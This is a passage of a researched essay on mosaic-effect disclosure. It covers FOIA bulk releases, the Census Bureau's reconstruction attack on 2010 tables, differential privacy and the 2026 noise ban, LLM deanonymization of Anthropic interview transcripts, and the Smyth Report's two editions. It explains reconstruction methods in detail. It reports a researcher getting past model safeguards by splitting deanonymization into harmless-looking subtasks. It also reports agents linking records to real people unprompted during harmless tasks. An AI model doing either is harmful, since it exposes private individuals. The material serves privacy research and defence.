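Describing the pieces publicly could also reveal the secret. The Department of Justice guide recounts a dispute over a letter from the British Home Office to American officials. The judge agreed to read the letter privately because the government might have been unable to explain the danger without revealing the information. The judge then upheld the letter's secrecy. The requester later disclosed that he already had another letter on the same subject, from a British consul. Britain stopped insisting on confidentiality, and the American government released the first letter. The case was not decided on a mosaic claim, but it shows why reading the withheld document is not enough to test one, since the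 judge had read the letter without knowing what the requester already had.

An agency can keep its secrets and still publish a test's results in general terms. The FBI could have stated how many files its testers combined, what they knew beforehand, and how many of their conclusions were right, all without identifying an informant.

### AI tools and released records

Software may make harmful combinations easier to find. In April 2026, Seldon's *Research Highlights Freedom of Information Act Risks*, an article for Homeland Security Today, reported on a graduate thesis by Melanie Simmons, a statistician at US Immigration and Customs Enforcement. The thesis, *Leaving the FOIA Window Open*, argues that Congress designed FOIA for paper, whereas agencies now release data in bulk and AI can combine it. Requesters don't have to explain their purpose, so someone can spread requests over several years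 without officials noticing the pattern.

The Center for Homeland Defense and Security, where Simmons wrote the thesis, summarises it as showing that sophisticated actors already use large requests and lawsuits to reconstruct law enforcement databases. Seldon is more cautious and writes that combined releases can potentially be used in this way. Neither account identifies a database that someone has rebuilt or describes a trial of an AI tool, so the warning currently has the same gap as Webster's. (Other researchers have run experiments in which language models combine scattered details, though not with FOIA releases.)

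Simmons's warning would be easier to test than most mosaic claims. She recommends that agencies use AI to assess the risk before they release records. An agency could give an AI tool everything it has already published and the records it is about to release, then ask for the missing entries. Because the agency has the real database, it could count how many entries the tool recovered and how many it made up.

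## The 2010 census: individual records recovered from published tables

The US Census Bureau ran a test of this kind on its own publications. Its researchers used public tables from the 2010 census to work out records for individual people, then checked them against the confidential answers. Unlike the FBI with Operation Mosaic, the Bureau published its method, success rates and code. Partly because of the results, the Bureau changed how it protected the 2020 census. The results also started a long dispute about how much of the success was luck.

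Federal law forbids the Census Bureau to publish anything that identifies a person's answers. In 2010 the Bureau treated individual records as much riskier to publish than totals. According to *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census* (Abowd, Adams and colleagues, 2023), its rules limited releases of individual records to a 10% sample and to areas with at least 100,000 residents. But it published tables for single census blocks, the smallest areas on its maps, some of which had only one resident. It assumed that adding people's answers together was enough to hide them.

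### Subtraction and complementary suppression

The simplest reconstruction attack is differencing, which means subtracting one published total from another that covers nearly the same people. *Understanding Database Reconstruction Attacks on Public Data* (Garfinkel, Abowd and Martindale, 2018) gives the example of a block with two residents whose average age is 35. Either resident can double the average and subtract their own age to learn the other's.

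Statistical offices therefore withhold small figures, often any figure based on one or two people. In this invented table of patients with a rare illness, that rule applies to one cell:

| Town | Under 40 | 40 to 64 | 65 and over | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ashby | 12 | withheld | 6 | 20 |
| Milton | 9 | 8 | 13 | 30 |
| Both towns | 21 | 10 | 19 | 50 |

Ashby has 20 patients and the table accounts for 18 of them, so the withheld figure is 2. (In the same way, an overall AI test score published with all but one of its parts can give away the missing part.)

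Complementary suppression is meant to stop this. If the office also withholds Ashby's 6, a reader can no longer work out the missing figure from the row, but can still get it from the middle column, because 10 minus 8 is 2. So the office has to withhold four figures, the two older age groups in both towns. Ashby's middle figure could then be anything from 0 to 8.

A reader who knows the rule can narrow the possibilities further. The office would have withheld nothing unless at least one of the four figures was 1 or 2, and none of the four would be if Ashby's middle figure were 0, 3, 4 or 5. The reader can therefore rule out four of the nine possibilities, even though the office withheld three harmless figures to protect one. Garfinkel and colleagues similarly point out that when a database refuses a dangerous question, the refusal gives the attacker information.

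### A block of seven people

With more totals, an attacker can recover every record. Garfinkel and colleagues invented a block of seven people and a statistical agency that publishes these figures about them:

| Group | Count | Median age | Mean age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 7 | 30 | 38 |
| Female | 4 | 30 | 33.5 |
| Male | 3 | 30 | 44 |
| Black | 4 | 51 | 48.5 |
| White | 3 | 24 | 24 |
| Married adults | 4 | 51 | 54 |
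| Black and female | 3 | 36 | 36.7 |

The agency withholds the figures for single adults, Black males, white males, white females and three age groups. Its rule covers groups of one or two people, and it has added complementary suppression. The block is small enough to solve by hand:

1. A count multiplied by a mean gives a sum of ages. The four Black residents' ages add up to 194, and the three Black females' ages add up to 110. The fourth Black resident is therefore a male aged 84, although the agency withheld his row.
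2. The four females' ages add up to 134. Subtracting 110 leaves one white female, aged 24.
3. The three males' ages add up to 132. Without the man of 84, the two white males have 48 years between them. The median age for males is 30, so one is 30 and the other is 18.
4. The middle Black female is 36, and the other two have 74 years between them. The median age of the four Black residents is 51, which is halfway between 36 and 66. The other two females are therefore 66 and 8.
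5. The four married adults' ages add up to 216. Everyone except the child adds up to 258, so the two single adults have 42 years between them. Only the residents aged 18 and 24 fit.

An attacker can use a computer program instead of finding these shortcuts. The program treats each person's age, sex, race and marital status as unknowns, 28 in all for seven people, and turns each published figure into an equation. It then searches for values that satisfy all the equations at once. Garfinkel and colleagues solved the block this way in about two seconds on a 2013 laptop.

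The program can also check whether any other set of records fits the published tables. The real records must fit, assuming the agency made no mistakes and altered nothing. So if only one set fits, the attacker knows it is the real one without seeing the confidential data.

Each published figure rules out many possibilities. By the article's count, three males can have 317,750 combinations of ages, and only 30 of these have a median of 30 and a mean of 44. (The count seems to omit a thirty-first, in which the youngest is under one and the oldest is 102.) Even a mark showing that a figure was withheld narrows the possibilities. If the agency withheld the number of single adults because it was small, that number must be zero, one or two.

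Withholding the row for Black females as well would leave two possible solutions. But both include a 24-year-old white woman and a 30-year-old married man, so those facts would still be certain.

### How much error stops the attack

An agency could instead publish slightly wrong totals. In 2003 the computer scientists Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim showed that small errors are not enough if there are many totals. Suppose a database holds one secret for each of n people, written as x₁ to xₙ, where each x is 1 for yes or 0 for no. The attacker picks many random groups and asks how many people in each group have a 1. For a group G, the answer is

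a(G) = (the sum of xᵢ over everyone in G) + error, where the error is never larger than E.

Dinur and Nissim proved that if E is much smaller than √n, an attacker with enough answers can recover almost all of the n secrets. The number of answers needed grows only a little faster than n, and a computer can do the calculation efficiently. For 10,000 people, √n is 100, so errors of two or three people in each count would give very little protection.

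To see why, suppose the attacker considers a guess that is wrong about 2,000 of the 10,000 people. A random group will contain about half of them. Some of the mistakes will be too high and others too low, so they will partly cancel, but the guessed count will still typically differ from the true one by about 20 or more. The attacker can reject this guess after a few questions if the published counts are never off by more than three, but errors of several hundred would have hidden the difference.

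In the usual attack, described in *Reconstruction Attacks in Practice*, the attacker writes each noisy answer as a constraint, solves the constraints together by linear programming (a standard method for problems with many constraints), and rounds the results to 0 or 1. Its companion post, *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks*, reports successful attacks on Diffix, a family of commercial systems designed to prevent reconstruction while adding less noise than the theory requires.

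A census office publishes fixed tables and doesn't answer random questions, so the theorem does not prove that anyone could solve a particular census.

### The attack on the 2010 tables

Abowd and colleagues used 34 of the 180 sets of tables from the 2010 census, which contained about 5 billion statistics, or 16 for each person counted. They reconstructed five variables: block, sex, age, race and Hispanic ethnicity. Two of the tables together gave the exact number of males and females in each of 38 age bands on every block. At that level of detail, only each person's race and ethnicity remained to be determined.

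Published tables show 16 people on one block in Jefferson County, Alabama, of whom 12 were Black, 4 were white and none were Hispanic. Other tables give sex and age for each race, and only one set of 16 records fits them all. That set includes one man aged 67 to 69, who is listed as white. Anyone who knew his name, address and age could learn the race recorded for him in the file behind the tables.

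The researchers calculated the largest share of each block's records on which two solutions could differ. That share was zero in 70% of inhabited blocks. Those blocks held only 97 million people, about 31% of the population, because small blocks are easier to solve. Nationwide, at most 20.1% of the reconstructed records could be wrong about race, ethnicity or age band. An attacker could calculate all this from public tables, and so would know which blocks' reconstructions to trust.

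An earlier version of the attack used 32 tables and solved 65% of blocks. Adding two tables about race exposed another 14.3 million people.

These figures need qualifying because the age bands are mostly several years wide for adults, and because the Bureau had swapped some households' locations before making the tables. An attacker could therefore recover only the records as they stood after swapping. Of the reconstructed records, 91.9% matched people's actual census answers if an age in the right band counted as a match, and 46.6% matched if the age had to be exact.

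### Adding names

The reconstructed records have no names. An attacker can add them by matching a record on block, sex and age to a person on a list of names, addresses, sexes and birth dates, then assigning the record's race and ethnicity to that person. The Bureau tried this with commercial databases from around 2010, which were often inaccurate, and with a list taken from the census itself, which simulated an attacker with excellent information. It counted a re-identification as confirmed if the record agreed with the named person's real census answers.

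| People on the attacker's list | Number | Matched to a record | Confirmed | Confirmed share of matches | Same share if the attacker guesses the block's most common race and ethnicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, commercial list | 286.7 million | 166.1 million | 68.5 million | 41.2% | 45.9% |
| Everyone, census list | 276.0 million | 267.8 million | 208.5 million | 77.9% | 76.6% |
| Most exposed, commercial list | 908,000 | 587,000 | 560,000 | 95.4% | 3.3% |
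| Most exposed, census list | 3.36 million | 2.42 million | 2.30 million | 95.2% | 2.5% |

The "most exposed" people live on blocks where only one set of records fits the published tables. Nobody else on their block shares both their sex and age band, and their race or ethnicity differs from the most common one there.

The attack correctly inferred race and ethnicity for about 68% of 3.4 million such people. The paper's abstract gives the accuracy for all 3.4 million as 95%, but that figure applies only to the 2.4 million for whom the attack found a match. Swapping explains the gap, since an attacker with the complete swapped file would have found the same number of matches.

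### The comparison with guessing

The Bureau released results from earlier versions of the experiment before publishing this comparison with guessing. Ruggles and Van Riper (2021) objected in *The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment* that nobody could interpret those results without such a comparison. In the version they examined, 46.48% of reconstructed records matched a real person on the block in exact age, sex, race and ethnicity.

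They simulated 10,000 blocks and filled them with people drawn at random from the national distribution of age and sex. A randomly chosen combination of age and sex matched somebody on the block 52.6% of the time. Assigning everyone the block's most common race and ethnicity would be right for 77.8% of people. Multiplying the two rates gives 40.9%, not far below the Bureau's result. They also noticed that the Bureau's attack matched more records on large blocks than on small ones, as one would expect if many matches were accidental.

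In *A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack*, Francis (2022) used the same rule of guessing the majority race and called it a "non-attack" because it relies only on the kind of inference that census data is supposed to allow. The Bureau's later figures support both critics on overall accuracy, since guessing did better than the attack with the commercial list.

Abowd and colleagues reply that overall accuracy is the wrong measure, because an attack violates a person's confidentiality only if it reveals something that depends on her own answer. In 2020, 96.7% of people in Lincoln County, West Virginia, identified as white. Anyone can guess that a particular resident is white, and the guess would be just as good if she had never answered the census.

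In a block with nine white residents and one Asian resident, guessing "white" for everyone is right 90% of the time but wrong about the only person whose answer wasn't easy to predict. The last two rows of the table cover only people like that tenth resident, for whom guessing is almost always wrong and the attack is usually right. This is strong evidence that the published tables exposed individual answers, although it concerns a small part of the population.

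The researchers also criticise the simulation's matching. Several random guesses could match the same resident, whereas the Bureau's procedure used each resident once.

Ruggles and Van Riper also considered small blocks. On blocks with fewer than ten people, the Bureau's attack matched just over 20% of records, while random guesses got age and sex right only 2.6% of the time. They suggested that the 20% came from guessing the exact year within a five-year age group. That may be correct, but it assumes that the attacker already has the right sex, race and age group. Ruggles and Van Riper accept that anyone can rearrange one set of published tables into nearly perfect individual records, with ages in five-year groups. The two sides therefore disagree more about whether recovering these records does any harm than about what an attacker can recover.

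Muralidhar (2022), in *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack*, disputed the Bureau's earlier worst-case claim of 179 million re-identifications, about 58% of the population. He argued that a practically infinite number of reconstructions fit the tables, each giving the records different identities. The later calculation of how far solutions can differ answers much of this objection. A block may have a huge number of solutions that differ only in whether a resident is 31 or 32, and all of them would give the same race and ethnicity.

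Ruggles and Van Riper had similarly written that an intruder could not tell which inferences were true. *Confidence-Ranked Reconstruction of Census Microdata from Published Statistics* (Dick, Dwork and colleagues, 2023) presents an attack that addresses this problem. As the blog *Ted is writing things* explains, the attacker runs a randomised reconstruction many times and counts how often each record appears. Records that appear in every run are much more likely to be real than those that appear in a tenth of them, so the attacker can concentrate on the most frequent records. Dick and colleagues found that their attack did significantly better than guesses based on the general population from which the data came, so its success cannot come only from neighbours tending to be alike.

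Finally, the critics question how much harm an attack would do. Ruggles and Van Riper point out that census answers are not very sensitive, and that voter lists or property records often contain the same facts. *It's None of Their Damn Business*, a history of census privacy, adds that there is no documented case of an outsider using the census to reveal a named person's answers. This is limited reassurance, since such an attacker might well keep quiet. Still, the Bureau has shown that an attack would work, but not that anyone has carried one out.

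Abowd and colleagues respond that race was only an illustration. They expect other tables would let an attacker work out whether a couple is in a same-sex marriage, whether a child is adopted, or whether a household has more people than its lease allows. Those facts are more sensitive and harder to guess, but the researchers did not try to reconstruct them.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much any one person's record can affect what an agency publishes. Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith proposed it in 2006. Let D and D′ be two databases that differ in one person's record, and let M be the procedure, including some random noise, that turns a database into published figures. M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible publications,

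Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

If ε is 0.1, e^ε is about 1.1, so any result is at most about 1.1 times as likely with the person's real record as with a different one. By Bayes' rule, the publication can then multiply a reader's odds between those two records by at most about 1.1, whatever else the reader knows. If ε is 3, the limit is about 20. For a single count, an agency can meet the standard by adding random noise that averages about 1/ε in size, which is 10 people when ε is 0.1. The ε values of successive publications add up, so an agency that publishes more tables must add more noise to each or accept weaker protection.

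The Bureau adopted a system based on differential privacy for the 2020 census. When Abowd and colleagues ran that system on the 2010 answers and repeated the attack with the census list, the attack found matches for 671,000 of the most exposed people, down from 2.4 million. About 21.8% of those matches were correct, compared with about 20.2% for random guesses made in proportion to the races and ethnicities on the block.

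The older methods did much worse in the same tests. After the researchers swapped half of all households, 77.9% of the attack's matches in this group were still correct. Withholding small figures under the rules of the 1980 census would have removed up to 87.7% of the block tables that states use to redraw voting districts. Even that would not have guaranteed protection, because those rules did not include complementary suppression.

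The noise puts errors into every population count below the state level. Ruggles and Van Riper expected it to make the census much less useful for social, economic and health research. Abowd and colleagues answer that the figures are accurate enough for redistricting, the main legal use of the block tables. Both may be right, because random errors tend to cancel out when a mapmaker adds up hundreds of blocks but can overwhelm the figures for a small group in one county.

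### The 2026 ban on noise

In early June 2026 the Commerce Department, which oversees the Census Bureau, banned "noise infusion" there and at the Bureau of Economic Analysis. MTPR's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026), an NPR report, says the agencies must now either publish less detailed statistics or withhold some statistics entirely.

The ban seems to cover more than differential privacy. Garfinkel and colleagues class swapping as a kind of noise, and John Abowd, the Bureau's former chief scientist, told NPR that coarsening is the only protection left. If he is right, the Bureau cannot return to swapping, its 2010 method, either. Abowd said the Bureau would have to redesign its 2030 redistricting data completely, and he was "pretty sure" that most mapmakers would find the coarser figures unusable. He is not neutral, because he designed much of the system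 that the order bans. But the Bureau's test of the 1980 rules also suggests that withholding alone would remove most of the block tables.

A department spokesperson said that indiscriminate use of noise had undermined confidence in the statistics, but did not respond when NPR asked for examples. Talking Points Memo's *Right-Wing Groups Just Got a Big Win on the Census* reports that conservative groups had pushed for a ban because they believed the techniques helped Democrats in redistricting and in the reallocation of congressional seats. Statisticians told the outlet that such claims were based on misinformation. In 2020, the Bureau added no noise to the state totals used to decide how many seats each state gets.

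The rule affects more than the ten-year census. Bureau officials have since conceded that it will prevent them from publishing some data, according to Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss*. In August, the Georgetown University Center for Children and Families' *“Data Privacy” Concerns Could Mean Less Race and Ethnicity Data* (2026) warned of losses in statistics on race and ethnicity. Talking Points Memo's *A Critical Census Bureau Survey Is in Limbo* describes delays to the American Community Survey, the Bureau's detailed yearly survey, and a September protest letter from more than 100 groups. The survey had also lost its long-time head, so the rule may not be the only cause of the delays.

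A new administration could revoke the order before the 2030 census, but the Bureau is already in the middle of preparing for it.

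## The Anthropic Interviewer transcripts: language models that combine scattered details

The attack on the census needed tables of numbers and a program written to solve them, but a language model with web search can now do something similar with ordinary prose. On 4 December 2025, the AI company Anthropic published 1,250 interviews about how people use AI at work, after redacting some identifying details. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (2026), Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, reports matching six of them to published research.

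### How Li matched transcripts to papers

An AI system interviewed the 125 scientists in the dataset and asked each to describe a recent research project, from the first idea to the final output. A project can identify someone almost as well as a name, because few people have studied the same narrow problem with the same method. The scientists often gave the details gradually, in answer to follow-up questions, and may not have noticed how much they had revealed.

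Li first used a language model to pick out the transcripts that mentioned published work, and it found 24. For each one, a second model searched the web for matching publications, rated its confidence in every candidate and gave reasons for and against. Seven transcripts received a match rated "very high". Li then compared the methods, results, timelines and team composition in those transcripts with the papers, and accepted six matches. The seventh paper was probably still under review, so she could not compare it with the transcript, although the search had found earlier papers by mostly the same people.

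Six matches out of 24 is 25%, but the model had selected those 24 as promising, and the rate across all 125 scientists is about 5%. Some of the six were dissertations, which have one author and so point to one person, but a paper with several authors only narrows the search. Li had no list of participants to check the matches against, so the result depends on her own judgment.

Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than $0.50. Li got around the models' safeguards by dividing the work into tasks that each looked harmless. She described the attack only in outline and withheld her prompts and tools.

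### Anthropic's reply

Li wrote to Anthropic the day after the release, suggesting that it take the dataset down, at least temporarily, and ask the participants for consent again. Anthropic replied that the participants had agreed to the publication of their raw transcripts, and that it had advised them not to share identifying information if they wanted to stay anonymous. It called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". By 8 January 2026, it had clarified the dataset's description of the consent but done nothing else.

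In Northeastern University's *Anthropic’s ‘anonymous’ interviews cracked by professor with an LLM* (2026), a spokesperson adds that Anthropic attributed none of the responses to any individual. That is accurate, but the interviewer had told people in the general workforce group that "anything you share won't be personally attributed to you". A participant could easily have taken this as a promise that nobody would identify them. Whatever the participants agreed to, the redactions did not hide some of their identities.

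### Repeating the attack

A month after Li's paper, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, reported an attack on the same scientists. They used their own method, which did not need to divide up the task as Li's had. From 33 transcripts, their system named 11 people, and they judged nine of the names correct. Li's decision to withhold her prompts therefore delayed others very little, because anyone who read her paper knew that the attack worked and where to find the transcripts.

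*AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) extended the search to all 1,250 interviews. It reran the promising cases up to four times and kept a match only if the same person came up in at least three runs, which left 43 matches, or 3.4% of the dataset. Repeated runs filter out lucky guesses but not mistakes the model makes every time, so nobody knows how many of the 43 are right.

### Tests with known answers

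To measure how accurately a model could identify people, Lermen and colleagues found 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, whose identities were known because they had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles. They removed the links and other direct identifiers, then gave a web-searching model a summary of what each user had written. The model named 226 users correctly and 25 wrongly, and mostly gave no name for the rest. Its recall (the share of people it correctly identified) was 67%, and its precision (the share of its guesses that were right) was 90%. Each profile cost $1 to $4 to process.

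In a larger test, the attacker started with 987 LinkedIn profiles and had to find each person's account among about 89,000 on Hacker News. Lermen and colleagues compared their method with one that Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov used in 2006 to match anonymous Netflix ratings to public film reviews.

| Method | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|
| Adapted Netflix method | 0.1% | 0.1% |
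| Search for the most similar profile | 26.3% | 4.4% |
| The same search, then a language model compares the 100 best candidates | 54.2% | 45.1% |

Most of the gain at 99% precision came from the last step, in which the model compared the candidates much as an analyst would. These users had not hidden who they were, so they were probably easier to find than people who want to stay anonymous.

Another of their tests shows the mosaic effect growing as details accumulate. They took Reddit users who discussed films, split each user's posts into two sets, and tried to match the sets. At 90% precision, they matched 3.1% of users whose two sets had only one film in common and 48.1% of those with ten or more in common.

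All these tests assume that the right answer is somewhere among the candidates. If it often isn't, precision falls. Let π be the share of targets who have a match in the pool, r the recall, w the share of matchable targets for whom the attacker names the wrong person, and f the share of unmatchable targets for whom the attacker names anyone at all. Then

precision = πr / (πr + πw + (1 − π)f).

Suppose r is 50% and both w and f are 1%. If every target has a match, 98% of the attacker's guesses are right. If only one target in a hundred has a match, only 33% are right, even though the attacker is just as skilful. An attacker can make up for this by guessing only when very confident, but will then find fewer people.

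Wen and Li built a test closer to the original interviews. They generated 822 artificial transcripts from public facts about real people who had introduced themselves on Reddit. The best models named the right person for 47% to 48% of the transcripts. The main difficulty was finding the right page. Even the most successful searches turned up the person for only 53% of transcripts, but when the person did appear in the results, the models gave the right name 91% of the time. Professors, whose work is listed publicly in detail, were the easiest to identify, and actors, who share their credits with large casts, were the hardest.

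Wen and Li also tried several defences on 143 transcripts that at least one model had already identified. Standard software for masking names and places left 85.3% of them identifiable by at least one model. This software masks particular categories of word, but the clue was often an ordinary phrase describing a role, a project and a period of years. Redacting the passages that earlier attacks had relied on worked better, cutting the models' average accuracy from 75% to 35%.

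Telling the models to protect privacy cut the rate further, to 22%. But in 58% of the answers that withheld a name, the model still described the person's job, employer or field in some detail, and a reader could often have used that description to identify the person.

### What has become cheaper

Lermen and colleagues argue that language models have mainly made these attacks cheaper rather than added new abilities. A skilled investigator would notice the same clues but might need hours for each person. The Hacker News test cost $1 to $4 per profile, or roughly $1.50 to $6 per correct identification.

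At Li's price, an attacker doesn't need a particular target. An analyst who spent two hours on each of the 1,250 interviews would need more than a year of full-time work and might end up with 43 names. Nobody would pay for that unless they badly wanted one of those people. A single attempt on every transcript with Li's method would cost less than $625, so an attacker can keep whatever turns up. When American courts accepted mosaic claims, they usually had in mind a foreign intelligence service or another patient adversary with staff to spare. That assumption is now out of date, at least for material that anyone can search online.

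Someone may assemble a mosaic without meaning to. Ko, Jeong and colleagues found in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (2026) that AI agents sometimes linked anonymous records to real people during harmless tasks, when nobody had asked them to identify anyone.

### Facts removed from training data

A language model might also combine details from its training data without searching for anything. In 2023, Berglund and colleagues found that a model trained on descriptions of a fictional chatbot, such as one that answers in German, could then behave like that chatbot. In a follow-up, *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) asked whether a model could infer a dangerous fact from the remaining hints if a developer deleted every statement of it from the training data.

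The researchers tested the idea with harmless facts. In one experiment, they trained GPT-3.5 further on thousands of statements, each giving the distance or direction between a known city and an unknown place with a label such as "City 50337". One distance puts the place somewhere on a circle, a second usually narrows it to two points, and a third shows which point is correct. No single statement was enough to identify the place, and every known city was at least 2,000 kilometres away. When asked for the places' real names, the model answered correctly 56% of the time on average without writing out any reasoning. It could also name foods eaten in those places.

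The model already knew about Paris, so it only had to work out which city the label meant. It did worse when it had to construct the answer itself. It could define simple functions such as x + 14 after training on their inputs and outputs, but struggled with more complicated ones. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on the tasks both attempted. Treutlein and colleagues still thought the models of 2024 were unlikely to make such inferences in cases that mattered for safety.

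Later experiments come closer to the original question. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch on text filtered to remove documents about dual-use biology (biology with both peaceful and harmful uses). The filtered models scored no better than chance on questions that offered no list of answers to compare, so they had apparently not reconstructed the missing facts from the rest of the text.

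This is only moderately reassuring. The stricter filter removed more than 8% of the documents, because the researchers preferred to delete too much, and it probably removed many of the hints along with the facts. A more selective filter is hard to build, since, as *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) points out, hazardous and harmless knowledge share vocabulary and concepts. The models were also small by current standards. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Rathi and Radford in which filtering reduced knowledge of the removed subject more in larger models. If larger models were filling the gaps by inference, one would expect filtering to reduce their knowledge less, but the largest model in that study was even smaller than the models discussed here.

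The filtered models did well once O'Brien and colleagues gave them a passage containing the answer. Search can therefore recover deleted information that the models could not infer. The researchers add that the model may give limited help in such a case, because a person could run the same search. The deanonymization studies suggest that this underrates the model's help when the answer is hard to find, since finding and comparing candidates was the laborious part.

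### Where a hazardous detail differs from an identity

Paris and a professor of biology are both entries on a list that already exists. An attacker has to pick the right entry, and a public page will usually show whether the choice fits. Some details that an auditor might withhold are like this:

- **A named weakness.** If a report says that a model exploited a catalogued flaw in a certain kind of software, the date and the severity may leave only one entry in the public catalogue.
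- **A product.** A few features and a release date can be enough to identify it.
- **A dataset.** The number of questions, the subject and the average human score may match only one published test.

An unpublished laboratory method, by contrast, has no list of candidates and no page to check, so π in the formula above is zero for anyone who relies on searching. A model can still propose a method, but someone with the right materials and skills has to try it, and a failed attempt may not show which step was wrong. Livermore's physicists needed experienced weapon designers to judge their bomb design, and Morland's readers learned from the government's affidavits that his design was broadly right.

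A model's confidence in a suggested method is a poor substitute for testing it. In Wen and Li's tests, two models gave fewer confident answers after losing access to the web, but more than 93% of those answers were still correct. When a third, DeepSeek-V4 Flash, claimed very high confidence, its accuracy fell from 99% with web access to 55% without it. Wen and Li could tell which models' confidence was reliable because they knew the answers, which someone trying to reconstruct an unpublished method would not know. Plausible suggestions could still save a capable team some work by helping it avoid blind alleys, as Judge Warren worried, but they could also lead it into new ones.

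Some unpublished details, however, are easy to test. Anyone can try a prompt that might defeat a chatbot's safeguards and see the result in seconds, and a programmer can run a suspected exploit on their own computer. An auditor who withholds such a detail can't assume that readers have no way to check their guesses.

A reader can also identify a method already published in a journal from a few details, much as they could identify a person, even if the method is hard to carry out. If an audit report describes the method's purpose, its approach and roughly when someone developed it, a reader can search for the paper. Li's system searched for papers this way, using the scientists' descriptions of their own research.

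## The Smyth Report and the Bethe memorandum: one text released in different versions

A reader with two differently censored copies of a document may not need to search for or deduce what is missing, because one copy may print what the other leaves out. The Smyth Report on the wartime bomb project appeared in two versions within a month in 1945, and Soviet translators found such a difference between them. Researchers later found many more such differences in Cold War papers that several agencies had reviewed separately, including a secret history of the hydrogen bomb programme that Hans Bethe wrote in 1952.

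### The rule for what the Smyth Report could include

Henry DeWolf Smyth, a Princeton physicist who had worked on the project, wrote the report at the request of its director, General Leslie Groves. Smyth wanted citizens to know enough to judge nuclear policy, while Groves wanted a clear limit on what people leaving the project could say. They could repeat anything in the report, but in his foreword Groves threatened anyone who disclosed more with penalties under the Espionage Act. According to *Los Alamos and the Smyth Report* (Wellerstein, 2012), he also asked for more names in the report because he feared that scientists who felt overlooked would give away secrets while claiming credit.

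Smyth and Richard Tolman, Groves's scientific adviser, agreed on criteria for release. Information had to be important for understanding the project as a whole, or be of real scientific interest and likely to help American scientists. It also had to meet at least one of four conditions:

- Competent scientists generally knew it already.
- Competent scientists could deduce or guess it from what was already known, together with the fact that the project had succeeded.
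- It had no real bearing on the production of atomic bombs.
- A group of 15 competent scientists, at most five of them senior, could discover it in a well-equipped college laboratory within a year.

(The original joins its clauses with "and" and "or" and leaves the grouping slightly unclear, but this is the most natural reading.)

The second condition allows for what Bostrom later called an idea hazard, since foreign physicists would learn from the bomb's success that the problem could be solved.

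The last condition is based on the work needed to rediscover a secret, with a limit of 15 person-years. An official could in principle test this by hiring the 15 scientists, and Livermore's Nth Country Experiment was later a fairly similar test with a smaller group. Some of the people who checked Smyth's manuscript in 1945 had only hours to read it, so they had to guess how much work rediscovery would take.

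The criteria also judge each fact separately. Suppose a report contained 20 facts, each of which would take such a group a year to discover. All of them would pass, but a country with only one such group could save 20 years by reading the report. Critics at the time argued that Groves was guarding details while giving away the big picture, and that anyone who had the big picture would find the details along the way. The French nuclear scientist Bertrand Goldschmidt later agreed that nothing helps a new programme more than "knowing in advance which lines of approach can or cannot lead to success". He still thought publication wise on balance, because complete silence would have led to leaks.

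Smyth had trouble applying the rule. In April 1945 he wrote to J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of the Los Alamos laboratory, that the report would have to omit all the attempted solutions to bomb design but could keep the nuclear physics. Groves also wanted to cut the metallurgy and much of the chemistry, reasoning that an average scientist could not do this work without materials that were hard to get. "I am not entirely clear how this criterion should be applied," Smyth added.

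The cuts were noticeable. The chapter on Los Alamos hardly gets past April 1943, and for years chemists and metallurgists wrote Smyth angry letters about having been left out. In the preface to *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, Smyth (1945) warns that secrecy affected both the content and the emphasis, but doesn't say where. A reader who knew the rule could work out some of this. If the report included the physics of a process but little of the chemistry, the chemistry was probably the part that a college laboratory couldn't repeat.

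### The missing sentence

The Army printed about 1,000 copies of the report by lithography and released them to the press in August 1945. A scanned volume of the project's internal history contains this lithoprint and a British pamphlet, HM Treasury's *Statements Relating to the Atomic Bomb* (1945). One paragraph in the lithoprint explains that some by-products of fission interfere with a reactor's chain reaction, an effect physicists call poisoning. It ends by disclosing that "an unforeseen poisoning effect of this kind very nearly prevents operation" of the reactors at Hanford, the plutonium plant in Washington state.

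Princeton University Press had its own edition in bookshops by 10 September. An online transcription of Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, which uses the Princeton title, ends the paragraph after the definition of poisoning. Groves had considered the Hanford problem a borderline secret while Smyth was writing, and later histories report that he ordered the cut.

Under the release criteria, the sentence probably should never have appeared. Competent scientists could easily have worked out that poisoning might occur. But according to the sentence, the project had not foreseen how serious the effect would be, even after studying fission products at length, so fifteen people in a college laboratory could hardly have been expected to foresee it in a year.

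The August lithoprint already had a small gap. The sentence says the subject will be discussed later, but the paragraphs on Hanford at the end of the chapter don't return to it. They discuss the difficulty of sealing the uranium in metal jackets, and then report that the reactors are running well. Perhaps an editor removed a fuller account and overlooked the reference to it, or perhaps Smyth never wrote one. An attentive reader of the lithoprint alone could have noticed that something was missing. The September cut could also have been innocent, since a copy editor might have removed the sentence just to fix the broken reference.

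### What the Soviet translation shows

The Soviet Union had typeset a Russian translation by mid-November 1945 and published about 30,000 copies in January 1946. In September 1948 Arnold Kramish, an American physicist, compared it with the American editions. The translation named the Princeton edition as its main source and shared that edition's small changes, but included the missing sentence word for word. Kramish concluded that at least one Soviet specialist had studied the report in great detail and that the information about Hanford "most certainly has been compromised".

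His evidence strongly suggests that somebody working on the translation had both versions of the text, since it is hard to see how else the sentence could have got into a book based on the Princeton edition. Some later accounts go further and claim that the deletion showed Soviet scientists how important the sentence was. This is plausible, since most other differences between the editions were cosmetic, such as full first names in place of initials, and the removal of a technical fact would stand out.

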